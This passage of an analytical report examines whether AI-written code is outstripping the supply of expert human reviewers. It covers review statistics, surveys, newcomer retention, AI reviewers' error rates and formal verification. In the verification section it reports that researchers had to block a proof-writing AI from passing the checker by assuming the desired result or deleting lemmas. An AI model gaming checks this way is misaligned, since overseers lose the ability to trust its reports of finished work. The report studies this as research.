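extra fixes within 7 days:   10 × 1% = 0.1 per 1,000 pull requests
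```

In the study, authors opened a bug fix within seven days of about 455 in every 1,000 pull requests. An extra 0.1 per 1,000 would be too small to notice against that baseline, but ten more bugs as serious as Heartbleed per 1,000 changes would be a disaster.

Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert or fix the change that caused it. A withdrawal function that fails only when two requests arrive together might run for months without trouble. If fewer people read the code, fewer can spot the fault in the meantime, so a lack of fixes can result from less review as well as from good code.

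The study has no data on outages, security breaches or how hard the code is to maintain. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, more than new features, which rose 2.1-fold. The records don't show whether these fixes were for old bugs or for bugs in the new AI-written code.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found no broad decline in code quality after developers adopted AI, and no fall in the share of pull requests that projects merged. It covered 1,240 open-source projects whose developers had published their conversations with AI coding tools. But most of these projects were small and did little review to begin with. Together they had about 658,000 commits (saved changes) and only 9,510 pull requests, so most of the code probably never went through review. The study is reassuring about AI-written code in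 small projects, but it provides little evidence about reviewers.

Fang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by He and colleagues of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Those projects sped up briefly, but their code showed a lasting increase in complexity and in warnings from automatic checkers. Added complexity rarely leads anyone to revert a change the same week, but it makes the code harder for the next person to review.

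### Open-source AI projects still review most changes

Bodkin and colleagues counted reviews in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before AI agents were writing whole pull requests, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

The researchers found traces of AI in about 17% of pull requests by the end, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. Among merged pull requests without such traces, review coverage stayed close to 80% throughout. Coverage was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappears when they give more weight to projects with more contributors.

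Human review was far less common for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from 5% to 15%. The researchers chose the accounts by volume alone, so they can't say how much of this code AI wrote.

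Comments also became rarer relative to the amount of code. Reviewers wrote about 4 comments per 1,000 lines in early 2024. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 when there was no trace of AI and 1.4 when there was. This sounds as if reviewers had become less than half as attentive, but the published counts suggest a smaller change:

| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | Average lines | Comments per pull request |
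|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no trace of AI | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, trace of AI | 772 | 1.11 |

Pull requests contained more code to check, but comments per pull request fell by about a quarter. Most of the drop in comments per line came from pull requests getting longer. The line count includes automatically generated files, so some of the added length may not need close reading.

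These projects also seem to be short of reviewers' time. They still assigned a person to most changes, but the reviews became less detailed, whereas the company that set the target let more changes through without a human reviewer. Comment counts don't measure whether the reviewers understood the code.

### What do reviewers say?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August. Of those who answered the question, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI tools arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often.

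In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, at least twice the median in the survey by Dorner and colleagues. But Newman's team invited only people who had recently commented on a pull request, so the difference doesn't prove that reviewing takes more time than it used to. Only 9% of those invited responded, and developers who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

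Some things had improved. Of the respondents, 47% said that pull requests lacked a useful description less often than before, while 20% said more often, presumably because AI tools write descriptions. Most also thought that AI had made their own reviews better and faster. Yet those who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

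Reviewers used to save time by trusting certain colleagues. One interviewee said they used to review less rigorously when they knew the author's code usually worked, but now had to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it. An author's good record is less informative if the author may not have read the code. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often.

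Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. They recruited partly from projects known to receive AI-written pull requests, so it isn't surprising that 78% reported having more pull requests to review. A more useful question asked whether they would accept a change that had passed its automatic tests without requesting further explanation. These are the shares who said this was likely or very likely:

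| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12% | 11% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than the table shows. The last two rows matter most for expert code. Hardly anyone would accept a change involving several threads without an explanation, whoever wrote it, and if AI wrote it, there may be nobody who can give one.

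Both surveys mainly show a shortage of time for review. The reports of developers who can't explain their own changes suggest that some teams are also losing expertise they used to get from the code's author.

### Volunteer projects

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied 294 popular open-source projects. (A DDoS attack sends a website more requests than it can answer.) The researchers used data from 2023 and 2024 to predict how many pull requests the projects would receive and merge in 2025, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers.

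The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 more per week. That is fewer than two extra per project on average, but the increase was very uneven. Kibana, for example, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

The largest change was for people who submitted only one pull request to a project. Projects merged about 41% of these pull requests instead of the predicted 50%, a relative drop of 18%. This fits maintainers' complaints about strangers who submit AI-written code they don't understand. But these one-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests per week. Nearly all the rest came from repeat contributors, whose merge rate fell by only 3%.

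The study didn't measure AI use. It attributes the difference between the predicted and actual results to AI, but that difference would also include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. The data also end in December 2025, before the surge in reports to curl and the Linux kernel.

Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open-source practitioners which remedies they were likely to adopt. Tighter automatic tests were the most popular, at 73%, and 71% were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. Only 34% were likely to bring in more people to sort submissions, for example by taking turns. Most projects would try to reduce how many submissions need a person's attention, which makes sense if they are short of time and have no money to hire anyone.

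In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) compare reviewers' time to a shared pasture, where each herder gains by adding another animal but overgrazing harms everyone who uses it. Similarly, a contributor gets the credit for an AI-written pull request and leaves the checking to somebody else. They cite a team of six reviewers that received 30 pull requests a day. If each took half an hour to review, every reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on them. The paper is an argument supported by developers' online discussions. It covers shortages of both time and expertise because it defines reviewer capacity as the two together.

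### Do experienced developers get the extra work?

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects before and after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Output rose, mostly because less experienced developers wrote more, but the code needed more rework. The projects' core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code.

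This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a shortage of expertise, because the extra work fell on the people who knew the projects best. But it doesn't show that less experienced people couldn't have done the work. Some of it may have been routine, and core developers may have done it because only they had permission to accept changes. The 6.5% increase also looks small now that agents write whole pull requests, and Kicinski estimated that AI reviews alone took up about half the time of the kernel's networking maintainers.

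A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after accepting it. The tests and description can look fine in a case like this, so only a reviewer who knows how the rest of the program uses that code is likely to object.

In another example from Baltes and colleagues, a model that has to fix a race condition may just add a short delay. In the withdrawal function, the delay might keep the two threads from colliding on a developer's computer, so the balance is correct and the tests pass. On a busy server, the threads can still collide. A reviewer who doesn't know much about threads could study this change for hours and still approve it.

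So far, AI may have added more ordinary code than expert code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was only 12% and could have been chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. But often only a few long-serving people know why old code works the way it does. If AI comes to raise output as much in older repositories, those people will have many more changes to review, and hiring more ordinary reviewers won't help them much.

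## Is the supply of capable reviewers growing or shrinking?

The number of experienced developers is still growing, and the number of capable reviewers probably is too, though more slowly. But fewer Americans are studying computing, companies have been employing fewer young developers, and beginners who let AI write their code seem to learn less from it. If these trends reduce the number of experts, they will do so mostly in the 2030s.

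### An older workforce

SlashData estimates that people aged 18 to 24 made up close to a third of the world's developers in early 2022 and 23% three years later. Over the same period, the share aged 35 to 44 rose from 22% to 26%. The firm concludes that fewer young people are entering the field and more experienced developers are staying.

The growth in the older group is too fast for that to be the whole story. SlashData's total rose from about 31 million to 47.2 million, so the number of developers aged 35 to 44 rose from about 6.8 million to 12.3 million. These people were 32 to 41 in 2022. If ages were spread evenly within each group, the 2022 total can't have included more than about 9.2 million of them:

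```
aged 35 to 41 in 2022:  7/10 × 6.8 million  = 4.8 million
aged 32 to 34 in 2022:  3/10 × 14.6 million = 4.4 million
```

The 14.6 million figure is deliberately generous, because it assumes there were no developers over 44. Even so, at least 3 million of the people aged 35 to 44 in 2025 weren't in the earlier count. They must be either late starters, who are still beginners, or existing developers the survey missed, who don't add to the supply.

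JetBrains' figures are easier to believe. JetBrains counts about 3.4 million professional developers aged 35 to 39, so nearly 700,000 turn 40 in a typical year. That is enough to explain why its count of developers aged 40 or over rose from 4.4 to 5.0 million between 2024 and 2025, even if some retired. The number of developers with long careers does seem to be growing, although years of experience made no clear difference to how well developers found faults in the experiments by Braz and colleagues.

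SlashData is more worried about the supply of young developers. The number of amateur developers fell by over a million in the year to early 2025, and the firm regards amateurs as the traditional source of professionals. It suggests that young people now have other creative outlets, such as modifying games.

### Fewer students and fewer junior jobs

US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%.

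The decline had begun by fall 2025, when Higher Ed Dive reported drops ranging from 5.8% at two-year colleges to 15% elsewhere. In spring 2026, enrolment was down 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year ones, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*. The centre's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts total undergraduate enrolment up 0.6% in fall 2026, so students weren't abandoning college altogether. Final figures are due in January.

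AI is only one possible cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technology fields, the cost of college, and new limits on federal loans to graduate students. The loan limits could partly explain the steeper fall in graduate programmes.

Some of the missing students may still end up writing software. The National Student Clearinghouse said of its fall 2025 data that students were moving to applied, data-focused and health-related programmes rather than leaving science and technology. A data science graduate will probably write code for a living, and JetBrains would count them as a developer. But data science graduates are less likely to have taken a course on operating systems or compilers.

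An 18% fall in students also doesn't have to mean 18% fewer experts. If the people who stayed away were mainly interested in the salaries, few of them might ever have learned to review kernel code. This is speculation, and the figures cover only one country.

Graduates also need a first job where they can learn. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% lower in July 2025 than at its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers held up. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, employment in this age group fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms.

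This makes it unlikely that young developers lost out only because their employers were struggling. It doesn't establish that AI was responsible, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed fewer beginners afterwards. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) compares American firms that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopting firms relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept rising.

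The two studies together are decent evidence that AI accounts for some of the fall, but they don't establish how much. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. The data end in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the agents companies use now.

### How many newcomers stay?

People can start working on the Linux kernel without a job offer, and newcomers are arriving in record numbers. LWN counted 262 first-time contributors to the 6.15 release in May 2025. The 7.3 release in October 2026 had 807. BayLibre, a company that contributes to the kernel, reported that the 7.2 release had 2,652 developers in total, then a record.

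AI has probably helped. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a Linux news site, cites an LWN finding that roughly 5% of the changes in Linux 7.2 were tagged as AI-assisted. Two releases earlier, the share was 0.2% (31 of 14,251). Some of the increase may come from people becoming more willing to use the tag.

Most newcomers don't become regulars. Corbet traced the 5,424 people who made their first contribution to one of the 5.x releases, which came out between early 2019 and mid-2022:

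| Releases they contributed to | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,943 | 36% |
| Two | 883 | 16% |
| Three | About 860 | 16% |
| Four or more | About 1,740 | 32% |

Of these people, 1,067 (just under 20%) contributed to at least one release in 2025. Corbet considers them still active, though a single small fix was enough to count. Only two of the 5,424 contributed to every release from 5.0 to 6.19.

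The 20 releases in the 5.x series averaged 271 newcomers each, so each produced about 53 people who were still active in 2025. If the newcomers to 7.3 stay at the same rate, that release alone will produce about 160. They may well not, because someone who used an AI tool to find and fix one bug has less invested in the kernel than someone who spent weeks on a first patch. But the rate could fall from 20% to 7% and the kernel would still gain as many lasting contributors per release as before:

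```
53 / 807 = 6.6%
```

This is the most encouraging evidence about the supply of experts in any single area. But it is about contributors, and only a few hundred of the kernel's two to three thousand regularly review other people's work.

GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* says AI helps people understand unfamiliar code and make their first contribution sooner. It gives no data for this, and GitHub sells an AI coding assistant. The kernel's numbers fit the claim about first contributions, but they don't show whether the contributors understood the code. But GitHub also expects contributors to outnumber maintainers by a growing margin.

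### Do people who rely on AI learn to debug?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized experiment with 52 developers, nearly all of whom had been coding for at least four years. They used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that keep several tasks going at once. (The withdrawal function goes wrong in the same broad area of programming.)

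Each developer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with the Trio library. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to write both programs in full, and everyone could search the web. Afterwards they all took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI.

The AI group's average score was 4.15 points lower, out of a possible 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.738). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 82%.

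The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all of its members finished both programs and four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They plausibly attribute the difference to how many errors each group encountered. The median developer without AI ran into three and had to work out what had caused them, while the median AI user ran into one. A reviewer needs both skills, because someone who can follow what a program does but can't tell why it fails would approve a lot of faulty code.

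How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
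| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The weighted average of these scores is 51%, which puts the average without AI at roughly 66 to 68%. So people who asked the assistant to explain things learned about as much as people who had no assistant. Only the two developers in the last row did clearly better, and two people are too few to support a conclusion. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

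The experiment took about an hour, and the developers had little reason to learn Trio because they received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible. A developer who expected to maintain the program for years might ask more questions. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, since agents require even less participation. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded, and it certainly doesn't prove that AI makes them slower.

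It is also getting harder to find people to compare AI users with. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did.

Other studies suggest something similar, but none is conclusive. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building web pages. Those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. But struggling students may turn to AI more often, which would produce the same correlation.

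*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of 36,000 GitHub users by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 as a natural experiment. After losing access, less experienced developers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. This suggests that beginners had been relying on poor advice. Today's models give much better advice, which would improve beginners' code without necessarily teaching them more.

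Top performers may be changing too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people develop elite skills, finds that newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with AI assistance. The study rules out some other explanations but doesn't establish that AI caused the change.

Employers could give people a stronger reason to learn. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. If they can't, development stops until they can. The researchers expect the prospect of an audit to make people study their code more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more. But an audit would test whether people understand a design and how it behaves, so they could pass without being able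 to spot a race condition in someone else's program.

### Why the number of experts can't show a decline yet

Suppose that 1,000 people a year take up some difficult kind of programming. One in ten becomes an expert after ten years, and each expert stays for another twenty. Every year 100 experts arrive and 100 leave, so there are always 2,000. Now suppose that the number of beginners halves in 2026 and never recovers:

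| End of year | New experts that year | Total experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2035 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2040 | 50 | 1,750 |
| 2055 | 50 | 1,000 |

A drop in the number of beginners would not yet show in a 2030 count of experts. Once the number of experts began to fall, even a sudden recovery in the number of beginners would take another ten years to help.

How long developers take to become capable reviewers depends on the kind of code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* assumes a delay of five to ten years, with developers whose learning suffered in 2025 taking on senior work between 2030 and 2035. Half of the kernel's networking reviewers in 2023 had made their first contribution more than ten years earlier. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on how people use AI at work reflect skills that people already have, and a count of experts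 has the same limitation.

An increase in newcomers also takes years to produce more capable reviewers. Few of the 807 newcomers to Linux 7.3 will be able to judge a difficult memory-management patch before the 2030s. The people reaching ten years' experience in 2026 started in 2016, long before AI could write much code. The number of experienced developers should therefore keep rising for several years, whatever happens to beginners now.

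Departures reduce the supply of reviewers immediately. Losing 200 of the 2,000 experts in the example to overwork this year would shrink the supply as much as halving the number of beginners would by the end of 2039. Stoakes's decision to stop reviewing memory-management patches is a single case, but the maintainers of curl and the kernel's networking code describe similar pressure.

A decline in the supply of reviewers would show up in the number of people who start reviewing each year before it showed up in the total number of experts. In 2023, Kicinski found far fewer first-year contributors among the kernel's networking reviewers than among its patch authors. Repeating that count now would show whether any of the new contributors have started reviewing other people's patches.

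## Can AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs replace scarce experts?

AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs can only partly replace scarce experts. AI reviewers find many faults cheaply, but in a November 2026 test every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. A machine-checked proof can spare people from reading a program line by line, but someone who knows what the program is for still has to check that the proof proves the right property.

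By 2024, OpenAI had a model, CriticGPT, that outperformed its paid code reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT, which is related to GPT-4, to write critiques like those the contractors ranked highly.

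CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the contractors sometimes didn't know the library a program used, and the researchers thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the model.

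CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. But this requires people with time to edit, and the kernel's networking maintainers have little to spare.

### How many wrong patches get past an AI reviewer?

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 passed the project's usual tests, but after running stricter tests and rechecking every result, the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

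Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12 cents |
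| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

The stricter tests reject about 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the usual ones. If 1,000 such patches arrived, Opus at high effort would do this:

```
wrong patches accepted:     167 × 25/55 = 76
correct patches accepted:   833 × 33/35 = 785
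share of accepted patches that are wrong:  76 / (76 + 785) = 8.8%
```

For 12 cents a patch, the reviewer nearly halves the share of wrong patches, but it also rejects 48 correct ones. That might be good enough for a small website, but a project that wants to end human review of its cryptographic code would still have 76 wrong patches.

Some of the accepted patches may not be wrong, though. The stricter tests come from the official fix, which can do more than the bug report asked for. An AI model later reviewed the 55 patches counted as wrong and judged that the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six and didn't require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. Six patches are too few to show that Opus is reliable when the requirement is clear, but the difference suggests that much of the disagreement between Opus and the tests was about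 what the code was supposed to do.

Across all settings, the AI reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. A person who read the feedback and ignored the verdicts would catch more wrong patches, but would have to read the feedback on every patch. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI reviewer check code changes, so they had little commercial reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

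### Instruction files for coding agents

AI reviewers did far worse in another November study, but they were reviewing instruction files, which are quite unlike ordinary code. Many projects now contain these files, which tell coding agents in plain English which commands to run, which conventions to follow and what to leave alone. No compiler or test can reject a bad instruction, so review is the main safeguard.

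Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that reviewers had raised about such files in 446 pull requests, then gave the same pull requests to three AI reviewers. OpenCode raised 75 of the concerns (3.9%), Claude Code 62 (3.2%) and Codex 25 (1.3%). Together they raised only 132 (6.9%).

An AI review got credit only if a passage in it raised the same concern as a human reviewer, in the same direction. It got no credit for valid concerns that people had missed. The 3.9% therefore doesn't show that AI misses 96% of the faults in a kernel patch. On source code, Yang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which single tools recovered 20–32% of the reviewers' concerns, and another in which the best tool scored 73–77%.

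The tools did best on claims they could check, such as a command that won't run. Even there, OpenCode once praised a file for its correct folder structure when the file mentioned a folder that didn't exist. Reviewers had complained 146 times that an instruction was too trivial to include, and the three tools together raised only one of those complaints. Experts on a project do a lot of this kind of judging, including whether a change should exist at all.

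### Does it help to use a different model?

A model that gets a rule wrong when it writes code will probably get it wrong again when it reviews the code, because it relies on the same training data both times. If it treats MD5 as a safe way to store passwords, asking it to check its own password code won't help. A model from another company may have learned different things, but it may also have learned from many of the same websites.

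The Django experiment shows how little a second reviewer from the same family can add. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have accepted about 13:

```
26/55 × 28/55 × 55 = 13
```

In fact, both accepted 21. This could be because they share blind spots, or because some patches are hard for any reviewer or aren't actually wrong. Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 of the patches it reviewed a second time, so asking again didn't help either.

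Zietsman (2026) tested models on rules that a reader can't work out from the code. One function calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, with the figures for jets and piston aircraft swapped. Claude's five reviews all described the swapped figures as correct, while Gemini's five all caught the mistake. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis. Four models reviewed it five times each, and none of the 20 reviews caught the fault. The experiments were small and used bugs chosen to make the point, and Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time. But the results show that models from different companies can miss the same fault.

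For a larger experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude, a third of them code. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply be the better reviewer.

A different model can even make things worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming contest problems, then review and if necessary rewrite each other's solutions without running them. These are the shares that passed hidden tests:

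| Who wrote the solution | No review | Claude reviewed | Codex reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's work, three failing solutions became correct and 13 correct ones became wrong. But Codex improved its own solutions when it reviewed them, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. The reviewer's ability seems to matter more than whether a different model wrote the code, so a project with expert code can't make up for a weak AI reviewer by adding a few more from other companies.

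AI reviewers can also wrongly criticise correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can make models do this more often. The Django reviewers rejected few correct patches, perhaps because they were told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

### Do AI reviewers save maintainers time?

GitHub's Copilot Reviewer comments on a pull request, and a person still decides whether to accept it. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, followed 689 maintainers who started using the tool and 1,902 who didn't, all working on Python projects. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more comments on each.

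Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level. Those from bots, mostly simple programs that do routine updates, kept rising. Human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were merged slightly faster than those it hadn't, but bot pull requests took longer.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer made reviewing more efficient but increased the total burden. However, maintainers chose when to start using it, and a maintainer who expects a busy few months has a good reason to adopt one, which could account for part of the increase. Nothing in the study suggests that the tool left maintainers with less work.

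*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that projects should stop requiring human review for most changes. Monperrus contends that people reading AI-written code mostly approve whatever looks right, so their reviews slow development without providing much assurance. Monperrus accepts that an author and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and suggests using several different models to guard against mistakes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

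This argument is reasonable for ordinary code, particularly since human reviewers miss so much. At the company that doubled its output, AI reviewers took over some of the checking without a visible rise in quickly discovered mistakes. But changes to kernels and cryptographic libraries would usually count as high-risk, so Monperrus's proposal would still require human reviewers where they are scarcest. It would mainly help by freeing specialists from routine reviews.

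Open-source projects, by contrast, have recently moved toward more human review of AI-written code. In a sample that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But in many cases the only reviewer was the person who had asked the AI to write the code.

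### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Formal verification means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a program meets a written specification, an exact description of what the program must achieve. Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification:

```
for every list L:
    each number in sort(L) is no larger than the number after it
```

An AI system could respond with this program:

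```
function sort(L):
    return []
```

A proof checker, which is a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules, can correctly accept a proof that a routine meets its specification even if the routine throws away all the data. Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no numbers.

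The author of the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Even that repair needs care. For the input [3, 1, 3], these outputs would be acceptable:

| What the specification requires | Acceptable outputs include |
|---|---|
| Numbers in order | [] |
| Numbers in order, with every input number appearing and no others | [1, 3] |
| Numbers in order, each appearing as often as in the input | Only [1, 3, 3] |

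An expert who has a checked proof can read the specification instead of the routine, which might be hundreds of lines of clever code. The specification is much shorter here, but nothing in its original version points to the missing requirement, so the reader has to think of the empty list unprompted. The final version still doesn't limit how long the sorting may take.

Unlike tests or a careful reader, a proof can reliably rule out a race condition in the withdrawal function. A specification can require the balance to be right for every possible order of the two threads' steps. The faulty function can't meet that requirement, so nobody could produce a proof that the checker would accept. But if the specification describes only one withdrawal at a time, the function passes and the race condition remains, so someone has to know that the bank's server handles several requests at once.

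Teams often prove only some of the properties they want their software to have. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* gives the example of a login program that is proved never to crash or accept a wrong password, but not proved to lock the account after three wrong attempts. The label "formally verified" therefore means little unless the reader knows which properties the proof covers.

### Who writes the proofs?

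Until recently, very few people could. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the effort as of 2009: 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Kleppmann guesses that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, and calls this a "wild guess". If there were 300 of them, a million lines of code at seL4's rate would keep them all busy for almost eight years:

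```
1,000,000 / 8,700 × 20 = 2,300 person-years
2,300 / 300 people     = 7.7 years
```

AI has greatly changed this part of the work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to prove the lemmas (smaller results that help prove larger ones) of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. A difficult Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days. The model proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris, and another 217 about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust, including its locks. Earlier AI systems had typically proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in mostly easier collections.

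The model wrote a proof, the checker reported the step that failed, and the model tried again, up to 30 times. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker verifies each proof. But the researchers had to block some ways to pass the check without proving the lemma, such as adding the desired result as an assumption or deleting the lemma.

People had already decided what the lemmas should be, though, which is a large part of the work. Iris's proofs are also public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. But the model proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to another proof system, so it wasn't just copying existing files.

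Models still struggle when they have to plan more of the argument themselves. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) contains 70 statements to prove about the designs of 12 real systems. The best model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of them (44%). Success depended heavily on choosing good invariants, which are facts about a system that stay true at every step, and on breaking them into manageable pieces.

### Faults that survive a proof

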